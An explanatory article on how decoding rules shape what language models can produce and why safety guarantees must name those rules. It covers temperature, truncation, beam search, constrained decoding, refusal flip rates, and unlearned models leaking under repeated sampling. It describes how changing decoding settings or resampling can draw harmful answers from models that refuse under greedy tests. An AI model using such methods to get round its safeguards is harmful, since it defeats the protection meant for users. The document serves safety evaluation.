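# Decoding and Sampling Settings in Language Model Guarantees

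## How decoding settings turn one set of weights into different behavior

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Training sets the numbers inside the network, called weights. To produce text, a separate procedure chooses an entry, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the response is complete. This procedure and its settings make up the decoding rule. Anyone who runs the weights on their own hardware can change the rule in seconds, without retraining.

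Decoding settings can have a large effect on behavior. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen models with downloadable weights on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions, at several values of temperature, the setting that controls how far sampling strays from the most probable tokens. When temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost accuracy because their output ran to the length limit or never reached an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. The test had only 50 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but one of the worst-hit models lost almost the same amount when La Rosa reran it in different software.

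Decoding settings also affect whether a model refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model switched between refusing and complying when given the same prompt again at the same temperature. The mean flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0, and judging each prompt by a single response misclassified 7.6% of them. Temperature 0 should leave no randomness, so the flips there probably come from variation in the software or in the judging of the responses.

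A safety guarantee is a claim about a model's responses, which depend on both its weights and its decoding settings. A model can therefore meet a standard in testing and fail it in use with the same weights if the decoding settings change.

### From logits to the probability of a response

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds somewhere between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. For each token v the network outputs a score z(v), called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

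p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

A response y to a prompt x is a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_L, which stops at a special end token or at a length limit. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with everything before it in view:

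p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

Plain sampling draws every token at random with exactly these probabilities, so it returns each response y with probability p(y | x). The resulting distribution over responses is the raw distribution. Other decoding rules produce other distributions from the same weights. If such a rule returns y with probability q(y | x), the density ratio q(y | x) / p(y | x) is how many times as probable y is under that rule as under plain sampling.

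### The common decoding rules

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes decoding rules that work one token at a time as first choosing a distribution over tokens at each step, then sampling from it or taking the most probable token. Its example has a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with logits 3, 2 and 0, which softmax converts to probabilities of about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%.

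Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so here it puts all the probability on *a* every time generation reaches this point in the text.

Temperature is a number T that divides the logits before the softmax:

p_T(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T).

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Values of T below 1 sharpen the distribution, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as T approaches 0. Values above 1 flatten the distribution toward equal probabilities for all tokens. No token's probability reaches zero at any finite temperature above zero.

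Truncation does reach zero. It removes some tokens from the draw and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1 again. The three usual methods differ in where they cut:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities are.
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because a fixed k is too strict where many continuations are reasonable and too loose where only one or two are.
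- Min-p sampling, from Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, multiplies the top token's probability by a base value, typically 0.05 to 0.1, and keeps every token at or above the result.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the effect of decoding settings with a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "dispersion of". At temperature 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3, this falls to 34.4%, and the remaining probability spreads over words that do not fit. Top-p sampling at this temperature can still pick "water", with a probability of 3.8%, while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

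Most systems combine temperature with truncation, and the order matters. Aboulalaâ gives the conventional order as temperature, then top-k, then top-p. By default, llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, truncates before applying temperature. The order doesn't affect which tokens top-k keeps, because temperature never changes their ranking, but it can affect which tokens top-p and min-p keep, as the three-token example shows.

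| Decoding rule | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Temperature 1 (plain sampling) | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Temperature 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |
| Top-p 0.9 at temperature 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0 |
| Temperature 2, then top-p 0.9 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |
| Top-p 0.9, then temperature 2 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0 |

The last two rows apply identical settings in opposite orders. Token c comes up about one time in eight in one row and cannot come up in the other. La Rosa found that reversing the order had a modest effect on ordinary accuracy, moving scores by at most 4 points at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. A guarantee that some output can never occur is far more sensitive to the order.

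Beam search looks more than one token ahead by keeping a fixed number of partial responses, called the beam width. At each step it extends every unfinished response by every possible token, scores the results by their probability so far, and keeps only the best few. Finished responses stay in the pool, and the best one at the end is the output. *Best-First Beam Search* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) gives pseudocode for the method. With width 1 it is greedy decoding, and with unlimited width it is an exact search for the most probable response. At widths in between, it has no formal guarantee of finding that response. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) work through a case in which greedy search finds a translation with probability 0.18 and a beam of width 2 ends with a less probable one. Beam search became common in machine translation,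 but conversational systems have largely stopped using it.

Best-of-n selection works on whole responses. The system draws n independent responses to the same prompt, rates each with a scoring function, and returns only the highest-rated (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*). *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) puts such methods in a separate class from token-level decoding. The distinction matters little for a guarantee, since the user gets one response either way, so "decoding rule" here covers both. Best-of-n selection differs from repeated sampling, in which all n responses count, as when an attacker needs one harmful answer and can discard the rest.

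Different decoding rules can produce very different text from the same weights. Holtzman and colleagues prompted GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, with an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a width of 32 repeated the name of a Mexican university endlessly, and with a width of 64 or more, the output ended immediately. Plain sampling produced fluent nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros".

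### A two-branch example

A violation is any response that fails a fixed test for the guaranteed property. Suppose that, for some prompt, the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, ten endings are equally likely, so each complete response that starts with A has probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. After B, there is only one ending, so that response has probability 0.4, and suppose it is the violation.

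Greedy decoding picks A because 0.6 is greater than 0.4, then breaks a tie among ten endings, so it never produces the violation. Plain sampling produces it 40% of the time. Beam search of width 2 keeps both A and B after the first step. At the second step it compares ten responses with probability 0.06 each to one with probability 0.4, so it always returns the B response, which is the violation.

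| Decoding rule | Probability of the violation |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 |
| Top-p 0.5 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 30.8% |
| Plain sampling | 40% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 40% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 40% |
| Temperature 2 | 44.9% |
| Beam search, width 2 | 100% |

The density ratio of the B response is 0 under greedy decoding and 1/0.4 = 2.5 under beam search. Best-of-n selection can give almost any ratio in between, depending on the scoring function. With four draws, if the function ranks the B response last, selection returns it only when all four draws are B, which happens 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). If the function ranks it first, one B draw is enough, and selection returns it 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴).

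Greedy decoding is not always the safe choice. Suppose instead that the ten A responses are violations and the B response is harmless. Greedy decoding then produces a violation every time, plain sampling does so 60% of the time, and beam search never does. No decoding rule is inherently safer than another, because their relative safety depends on where the violations are in the tree of possible responses.

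### The form of a complete guarantee

For any decoding rule d and prompt x, the per-draw probability P_d(x) is the total probability, under d, of all the responses to x that are violations. A complete guarantee then has this form:

For every prompt x in the set X, if someone draws n responses under decoding rule d, the probability that at least one of them is a violation is at most ε.

When the draws are independent, the probability that at least one of n draws has the property is 1 − (1 − P_d(x))ⁿ. The statement must specify the prompts, the property and its test, the decoding rule, the number of draws and the bound ε. If a distribution over prompts replaces the set X, the bound holds on average, and individual prompts may exceed it.

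If a guarantee omits the decoding rule, the probability of a violation on one draw in the two-branch example could be 0, 0.4 or 1. Two testers could report "never" and "always" about the same weights and both be right. If it omits the number of draws, the probability of at least one violation under plain sampling could be 40% for one response, 92% for five or 99.4% for ten. The number of draws makes no difference under greedy decoding, at least in theory, because every draw is the same, so a test under greedy decoding doesn't show how fast the risk grows with more draws once sampling is on.

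The phrase "default settings" is ambiguous because defaults differ. In July 2026, La Rosa found a default temperature of 0.6 in the configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 in llama.cpp, and 1.0 in the interface documentation of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral's model cards recommended 0.15. For someone running the Llama model in llama.cpp, "default" could mean 0.6 or 0.8. A full specification also needs the order in which temperature and truncation are applied, and the length limit, since a response that stops at 32 tokens may not have reached the part that would fail the test.

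Published guarantees specify these parts to different degrees. *Lumos* (2025) certifies whole systems built on language models. Its model specification requires that a response to a prompt from a "harm-eliciting" distribution be safe with probability at least 0.99. Testers draw prompts at random, check the system's behavior on each, and compute a confidence interval. The specification fixes the prompts, the property and the bound, but the decoding rule is whichever one the tested system uses. The guarantee also doesn't cover a user who retries a prompt twenty times.

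Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, are more explicit. They define their target as the total probability, under the raw distribution, of all responses to one prompt that pass a fixed test. The test can be a string match, a code scanner or a trained classifier, as long as it always returns the same result for the same response. Their method computes verified bounds on that probability, which they say apply only to the given weights and prompts, at temperature 1 and with a length cap. They write that other decoding rules "are not covered". This narrows the guarantee, but a reader can tell when it applies.

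Changing only the temperature can also make the same weights score very differently on such a statement. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, studied a small GPT-2 model that turns the description of a machine part into a sequence of manufacturing steps. For a version trained on only 1% of the data, they calculated the probability that at least one of ten sampled plans puts the steps in a permitted order. That probability was 100% at temperature 0.5, 52% at 1.0 and 34% at 2.0. The method leaves out plans below a probability cut-off, so part of the drop may come from correctly ordered plans that were not counted. This property is desirable, but the probability of a violation is calculated in the same way.

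### Impossible, rare, and not the most likely

People who say that a model "doesn't" do something may mean that the behavior is impossible (its probability is exactly zero under the decoding rule), that it is rare (its probability is above zero but below some small number), or only that it is not the most likely response.

Calling a response impossible is a claim about the decoding rule's support, which is the set of responses the rule gives a probability above zero. Under plain sampling, no finite response is impossible. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the product for any finite response is also positive. If a response is impossible, either the decoding rule or a filter outside the model has excluded it, and changing the rule can make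 it possible again.

Whether violations are rare depends on their total probability, not on the probability of each one. If A had six thousand equally likely endings instead of ten in the earlier case, where every response that starts with A is a violation, each violating response would have a probability of one in ten thousand. The most likely response would still be B, at 40%. A tester who looked up the probability of any particular violation would find it negligible, even though six draws out of ten would be violations.

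Greedy decoding can also make a violation certain when it would be rare under plain sampling. Suppose that at every step, whatever came before, one token has probability 0.9, and that the only violation is the 100-token response made entirely of those top tokens. This is the most likely single response, but plain sampling produces it only about once in 38,000 draws, while greedy decoding produces it every time.

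Greedy decoding also doesn't reliably find the most likely response. In the original two-branch example, the most likely response is B, with a probability of 0.4 compared with 0.06 for each of the others, but greedy decoding never reaches it. Finding no violation under greedy decoding therefore supports only the claim that greedy decoding avoids the violation on the tested prompts.

Spieker and colleagues measured an example of the gap between these claims. Their manufacturing model, trained on 15% of the data, matched the reference answer on every test part under greedy decoding, but an average of more than 9% of its probability lay on sequences that greedy decoding never selects. Among the sequences above their probability cut-off, they found none with the steps in a forbidden order. They say this does not prove that the model never misorders steps, because they had not checked the sequences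 below the cut-off. The result is evidence that any misordering is rare at temperature 1, and it sets an upper limit on how common it could be.

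## Which responses a decoding rule makes possible or impossible

When a decoding rule samples one token at a time, it cannot produce a response if, at any step, it gives the response's next token zero probability. Removing one token at one step therefore rules out every response that begins with the tokens chosen so far followed by the removed token.

### Why untruncated sampling rules nothing out

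Because softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, sampling without truncation can produce every violation that fits within the length limit. Violations can still be very rare. For example, a 50-token response whose tokens each have a probability of one in a million comes up on average once in 10³⁰⁰ draws.

Software departs slightly from this mathematics because computers round very small numbers to zero. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models on servers, converts logits to float32, a 32-bit number format, before it samples. According to *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026), a token's softmax value in this format becomes exactly zero when its logit is more than about 103 below the highest one, a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵. *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) gives a cut-off of about 92 for bf16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. Most software subtracts the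 highest logit from every logit before taking exponentials, which stops numbers from becoming too large but doesn't prevent the zeros.

The random draw can also be inaccurate at much higher probabilities. The documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library, warns that its default float32 sampler is biased for events with a probability below about 10⁻⁷. A slower setting lowers that limit to about 10⁻¹⁴. A token with a one-in-ten-million probability matters to a service that generates billions of tokens, and its actual frequency may differ from the probability computed from the logits.

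Rounding is a poor basis for a guarantee because whether a token's probability rounds to zero depends on the temperature. If a token's logit is 110 below the top one, its probability rounds to zero at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the gap shrinks to 55 and the probability is about 10⁻²⁴, which is above zero.

A few models can give some tokens a probability of exactly zero without truncation, because they don't use softmax, which remains the standard choice. One alternative, sparsemax, subtracts a threshold from every logit and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the threshold so that the results add up to 1. For the three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0, the threshold is 2, so token *a* gets all the probability and the other two get none. Ji and colleagues treat sparsemax as another solution to the optimisation problem that yields softmax. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) proposes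 output layers of this kind that learn from data how many tokens to exclude. In such a model, the weights determine which tokens get zero probability.

### Where truncation puts its zeros

Truncation usually sets the logits of the removed tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. This gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero, so no number of draws will produce one at that step. The three common methods remove very different sets of tokens, depending on how concentrated the model's probabilities are.

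| Decoding rule | Tokens kept when one token has 99.99% | Tokens kept when 100 tokens have 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 1 | 95 |
| Min-p 0.05 | 1 | 100 |

In the first case, top-k sampling keeps the top token and 19 others, however improbable they are. Top-p keeps only the top token, because its probability alone exceeds 0.95. Min-p also keeps only the top token, because no other token has at least 5% of the top token's probability. The 19 extra tokens under top-k together have at most 0.01% of the probability at each step. Over a response with 1,000 such steps, the chance that at least one of them appears can reach 9.5%, and one unlikely token can change the direction of the rest of the response. When the model is uncertain, top-k is instead the strictest of the three.

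Refusals tend to resemble the first case, because a well-trained model is nearly certain how to begin one. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) compared top-k and top-p on Llama 3.1 8B. They found harmful responses to more than 90% of their test prompts under every top-k setting, notably more than under top-p. They attribute the difference to top-p's ability to remove almost everything except the refusal, while top-k always lets in alternatives. The figure counts prompts for which sampling could produce a harmful response, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would receive one.

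When top-k and top-p are combined, a token must pass both filters, so the support is the smaller of the two. Top-k 20 with top-p 0.95 leaves one token in the first case and 20 in the second. The support over a whole response is still huge. Lin and colleagues note that ten choices per step allow 10²⁰ different responses of 20 tokens, far too many to check one by one.

Truncation is also designed to prevent nonsense rather than harm. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) treats a model's output as the true distribution of language with some probability spread over words that don't belong, and truncation as an attempt to recover the true support, the set of words with positive probability in real language. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) gives a condition under which this works. If the model never overestimates a token's probability by more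 than τ, then any token it gives a probability above τ must have a positive probability in real language, and sampling only from those tokens avoids nonsense. But people do write harmful sentences, so these are part of the true support and even perfect truncation of this kind would keep them.

### How truncation can prevent a response from ending

Truncation can also break a guarantee that holds without it, because it redistributes the probability of the removed tokens among the remaining ones. Under top-p 0.9, the remaining tokens hold at least 90% of the probability, so each step multiplies a remaining token's probability by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Over 100 steps, the density ratio of a response can reach about 38,000. The 100-token violation described earlier reaches this limit because each of its tokens has probability 0.9, so top-p 0.9 produces it every time.

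Guarantees that require a particular token to appear eventually are the most at risk. The simplest is that the response ends. Welleck and colleagues proved that a model can stop with probability 1 under plain sampling yet never stop under greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling or nucleus sampling.

In most networks, steps such as layer normalisation keep the internal values, and therefore the logits, within fixed limits. The probability of the end token then never falls below some constant ξ above zero. Under plain sampling, the chance that a response is still running after t steps is therefore at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ. This approaches zero as t grows, so the response eventually ends with probability 1.

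If the end token always ranks below the tokens that the decoding rule keeps, its probability under the rule is zero at every step and the response continues forever. Welleck and colleagues showed that this can happen by constructing a small network in which the end token always has a negative logit and every other token has a positive one. The end token therefore ranks last at every step, so the response never ends under any rule that drops at least the lowest-ranked token.

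For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of ten tokens, and at every step the end token has a probability of 1% and the other nine have 11% each. Plain sampling stops after 100 tokens on average, and runs past 1,000 in only about one response in 23,000. Greedy decoding never stops, because the end token is never the most probable. Top-k sampling with k = 9 always removes the end token. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 does too, because it keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach 95%, and the other nine add up to 99%. Min-p sampling with a setting of 0.1 also removes it, because it requires a probability of at least 1.1%.

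The proof shows only that such models exist, so Welleck and colleagues also tested trained ones. They counted a response as non-terminating if it reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. Under greedy decoding, about 12% of responses from a simple recurrent network reached this limit, as did 1.5% from an LSTM, a more capable recurrent network. The rates fell to 0.06% and 0.13% under nucleus sampling with p = 0.2, and to zero under plain sampling. For a small GPT-2 model under greedy decoding, 38% of responses reached a lower limit of 500 tokens. No finite test can prove that a response would run forever, but the contrast with plain sampling suggests that the decoding rule was the cause.

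They proposed two fixes. The first changes top-k and nucleus sampling so that they always keep the end token, whatever its rank. The end token's probability is then at least as high as under plain sampling, so the (1 − ξ)ᵗ argument applies again. This doesn't help greedy decoding, which keeps only the most likely token.

The second fix changes the model itself, calculating the end token's probability so that it rises at every step. After t steps, all other tokens together have a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵗ, where ε is a small constant the designer chooses. With ε = 0.001, the end token has more than half the probability after at most 693 steps. It is then the most probable token, so greedy decoding must pick it. On GPT-2, this fix reduced non-termination from 38% to zero but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 20.9 to 27.3.

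Most systems rely on a length limit, which guarantees that the output ends but not that the response is complete. vLLM stops after 16 tokens by default, and it has an option to ignore the end token and keep generating. Whether a response ends at the model's end token therefore depends on the decoding rule.

### Endless repetition in reasoning models

Termination problems have returned in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Qwen's *Quickstart*, the guide to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, tells users of thinking mode "DO NOT use greedy decoding", because it can cause "endless repetitions". It recommends temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 instead. Many people choose greedy decoding for tests because it is repeatable, but Alibaba advises against it for ordinary use of these models.

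In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models loop. They gave open reasoning models problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature, with a rate of 76% for a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% for one with 32 billion.

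OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses under greedy decoding, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. A perfect copy would loop only as often as the original, so Pipis and colleagues concluded that errors in learning are a major cause of looping.

One explanation for repetition under greedy decoding is that some correct steps are hard to learn. Suppose that at some point in the training data, the correct next step follows 70% of the time and a restatement of an earlier fact follows 30% of the time. If a small model can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it does best in training by dividing the 70% equally among the five, giving each 14%. The restatement keeps its 30% and becomes the most probable option. Greedy decoding picks it, returns to much the same position and picks it again. Each repetition also raises the probability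 that the model assigns to another repetition.

This is a milder version of the result by Welleck and colleagues. The end token and the correct step both keep a positive probability in the raw distribution, but greedy decoding gives them zero probability as long as the repeated text ranks higher. Sampling can still select them, which is why a higher temperature reduced looping. The higher temperature didn't correct the underlying errors, and the small models still wrote much longer responses than the larger one. More randomness also doesn't always make a response more likely to end. In La Rosa's 2026 tests, some models ran to the length limit when the temperature rose to 1.3.

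vLLM now offers a setting that detects a repeating pattern and ends the response early. Like a length limit, it guarantees an end but not an answer.

### What constrained decoding guarantees

Top-k, top-p and min-p set token probabilities to zero based on the model's own ranking of tokens, so their effect on any particular violation is hard to predict. Constrained decoding uses a fixed rule instead. The user supplies a formal description of the allowed output, such as a programming language's grammar or a JSON schema. At each step, the software finds the tokens that would make a valid output impossible, sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest.

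Grammar-constrained decoding gives an absolute guarantee of valid output, such as valid JSON, because invalid outputs have zero probability. The guarantee comes entirely from the decoding rule, so it holds even for a network with random weights. Without the rule, even the best-trained model could produce invalid JSON. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that the method works with greedy decoding, beam search or top-k sampling, and with any model whose next-token probabilities are accessible.

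The guarantee applies only to finished outputs, so a length limit can still cut a JSON object in half. The order of operations also matters, because top-k sampling could remove every token that the grammar allows if it ran first, leaving no valid token to choose. The checker must also be correct. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that a grammar describes units such as keywords and numbers, while a model's token may contain several of these units or only part of one. Matching tokens to these units is the main source of complexity in such software, and a mistake there can let an invalid output through.

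Even a perfect checker guarantees only the form of the output. Suppose a bank requires a model's decision on a loan to be a JSON object with one field, "approved", whose value is true or false. Constrained decoding ensures that the output contains one of the two values, but not that the value is right. It also prevents useful responses such as refusing, asking for more information or saying that the application is incomplete, because the schema has no place for them. Adding a free-text field would make these responses possible again, but it would also allow harmful text.

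*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method doesn't extend easily to meaning. Software can compile a rule about tokens into a structure that shows efficiently whether a valid completion exists. But properties such as toxicity or politeness usually depend on the whole text, and a neural network has to judge them. The paper gives the example "he's got some attitude!", whose snarky tone doesn't come from any particular word. To check whether an acceptable completion exists, the software would have to generate and judge every possible continuation, which is infeasible.

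Lists of banned words have the same limit. vLLM enforces them by blocking the last token of a banned sequence when the rest of the sequence has just been generated. This can exclude a particular string, but it leaves paraphrases available.

### How constraints distort the remaining probabilities

Constrained decoding generally changes the relative proportions of valid outputs, whereas drawing from the raw distribution and discarding everything invalid preserves them. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The grammar accepts 00000 and any string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. Each has a raw probability of 1/32, so after discarding the invalid strings, each should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%.

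Constrained decoding gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. Both digits are valid at the first step, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 0, the grammar allows only zeros, so each of the remaining four steps doubles the string's probability relative to the raw distribution. The resulting density ratio is 2⁴ = 16. The other 16 valid strings keep their raw probability of 1/32 each. If 00000 stood for a harmful output that the grammar allows, the constraint would raise its probability from about 3% to 50%.

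The distortion arises because the checker tests only whether a valid completion exists, not how likely the model is to produce one. To preserve the original proportions, the decoding rule would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from that token, would produce a valid output. In the example, that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. Weighting the first step this way gives the correct probabilities, 1/17 for 0 and 16/17 for 1.

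Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, proved that constrained decoding does not distort a step only if this chance is the same for every allowed token. For Qwen3-8B, they measured the total variation distance between the constrained outputs and the correct distribution. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outputs, and it runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no overlap. The distance was between 0.17 and 0.68 for small JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid strings, and 0.996 for strings of balanced brackets. Without the constraint, the model would have produced a valid bracket string only about once in ten million attempts.

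Those bracket strings are an extreme case, but even the lower figures matter for a guarantee about rates. If someone measures how often a model's valid JSON outputs contain a wrong decision and then turns on constrained decoding, a distance of 0.68 means that the rate could change by as much as 68 percentage points.

Correcting the distortion takes time. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes the simplest method, rejection sampling, which draws complete responses and discards the invalid ones. This method preserves the proportions exactly but would need about ten million draws for each bracket string. Nie and colleagues proved that calculating the exact correction is also intractable for grammars in general, although they could do it for short lists of valid strings.

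Approximate corrections take less computation. Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to estimate the chance of a valid ending from information the checker already has. On average, this brought the outputs four to five times closer to the correct distribution by a standard measure of divergence, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with ordinary constrained decoding. The correction changes only the probabilities of tokens that the checker allows, so outputs are still guaranteed to have valid form. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the constraint switched on and rewards it for complete outputs. This adapts the weights to one decoding rule, so results measured under that rule may not hold without the constraint.

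## What tests of the most likely response miss

Benchmarks for unlearning (training a model to lose particular information) rely almost exclusively on greedy decoding. Developers also use greedy decoding to measure how much training text a new model has memorized. A greedy test examines one response per prompt. That response is often neither the most probable whole response nor a typical one, though testers may treat it as what the model is "most likely" to write.

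### Greedy, most probable and typical responses

The mode is the most probable complete response, and greedy decoding can miss it, as in the two-branch example. A typical response is the kind plain sampling usually returns, and it can differ from both the mode and the greedy response.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) describes a model that writes 100-word stories and misspells each word with probability 1/10. The arithmetic is the same as for the 100-token violation described earlier, but here the typical responses are the bad ones. The mode and the greedy response have no misspellings, while the average story has ten. A greedy test would therefore miss errors that appear in nearly every story.

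Conversely, the mode can be a bad response that sampling almost never returns. The best-known case comes from machine translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a model's exact mode for each of 2,169 English sentences it was translating into German. Exact search was possible because each added token lowers a translation's probability, so their program could abandon a partial translation once it was less probable than the best complete one found so far.

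The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Exact search, which always returns the most probable translation, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Greedy decoding scored 29.3 and beam search of width 10 scored 30.3, and neither ever returned an empty translation. Greedy decoding missed the most probable translation for 73.6% of sentences and beam search missed it for 57.7%, and these misses improved their translations.

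Empty translations end up the most likely because the many acceptable translations of a long sentence share the probability among them, while there is only one empty translation. Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.1% at the first step, and the tokens of even the best 30-token translation average 70%. That translation has a probability of about one in 44,000, so the empty one, at one in 1,000, is the mode. Plain sampling returns the empty translation about once in a thousand draws. A narrow beam drops it at the first step, but a beam wide enough to keep it will return it every time, because all the longer candidates eventually become less likely. With the wide beam, the density ratio of the empty translation is therefore 1,000.

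When Stahlberg and Byrne widened the beam, the search found the mode more often, and the translations became shorter and scored worse. The same effect probably explains why GPT-2 Large stopped immediately at beam widths of 64 or more in the experiment with the unicorn prompt.

Later models have the same problem to different degrees. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the exact modes of three models with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA, a base model, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA that other developers had trained to follow instructions.

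Yoshida and colleagues argue that even perfect training would not remove bad modes, where the mode is a model's most likely response. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and one training example in a trillion contains one of ten junk strings instead. A perfectly trained model gives each junk string a probability of 10⁻¹³ and each good abstract less than 10⁻³⁰. The mode is therefore junk, even though sampling returns junk only once in a trillion draws on average.

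In information theory, the "typical set" is the set of responses that together hold nearly all the probability. In their 2024 survey, Welleck and colleagues cite an analysis in which methods that seek the most likely response often return one outside this set. Testing the most likely response or the greedy response may therefore reveal little about ordinary use under sampling.

### Unlearned models under sampling

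Unlearning makes the difference easy to measure, because testers know which answers the model should no longer give. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted a leak whenever a response contained the keyword that answered the question. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten everything, but sampling produced correct answers.

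The samples give an upper confidence bound on each question's leak rate. If 1,024 draws contain no leak, for example, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. For 38% of the Harry Potter questions, the bound was above 10%, so the samples could not rule out a leak rate that high, though the actual rates may have been lower.

The pattern extends to harmful responses. Scholten and colleagues gave three small models requests from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts, and sampled 1,024 responses to each request. In the examples they plot, the sampled responses had a higher average toxicity score than the greedy response for every model.

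Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leakage grows when someone asks the same question repeatedly. Their metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k responses. They drew 200 responses per question and calculated the metric for k from 1 to 128. They used three benchmarks:

- TOFU has questions about 200 invented authors, and the model must forget 20 of them.
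- MUSE-News has questions about BBC news articles.
- WMDP has multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, of which they used the biology part.

On TOFU, a separate model judged whether each response implied the correct answer. Leak@k is therefore the chance that at least one of k responses is right, averaged over the 400 questions about the 20 authors. The table gives results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, at temperature 1 without truncation. NPO, BLUR-NPO and LoUK are existing unlearning methods, and RULE is the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose.

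| Model | 1 response | 8 responses | 128 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on all authors | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Results for one response don't reliably predict results for many. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO when one response is sampled, but more often when 128 are sampled. LoUK seems to leave a small chance of a leak on many questions, while BLUR-NPO's leaks are more concentrated on a few.

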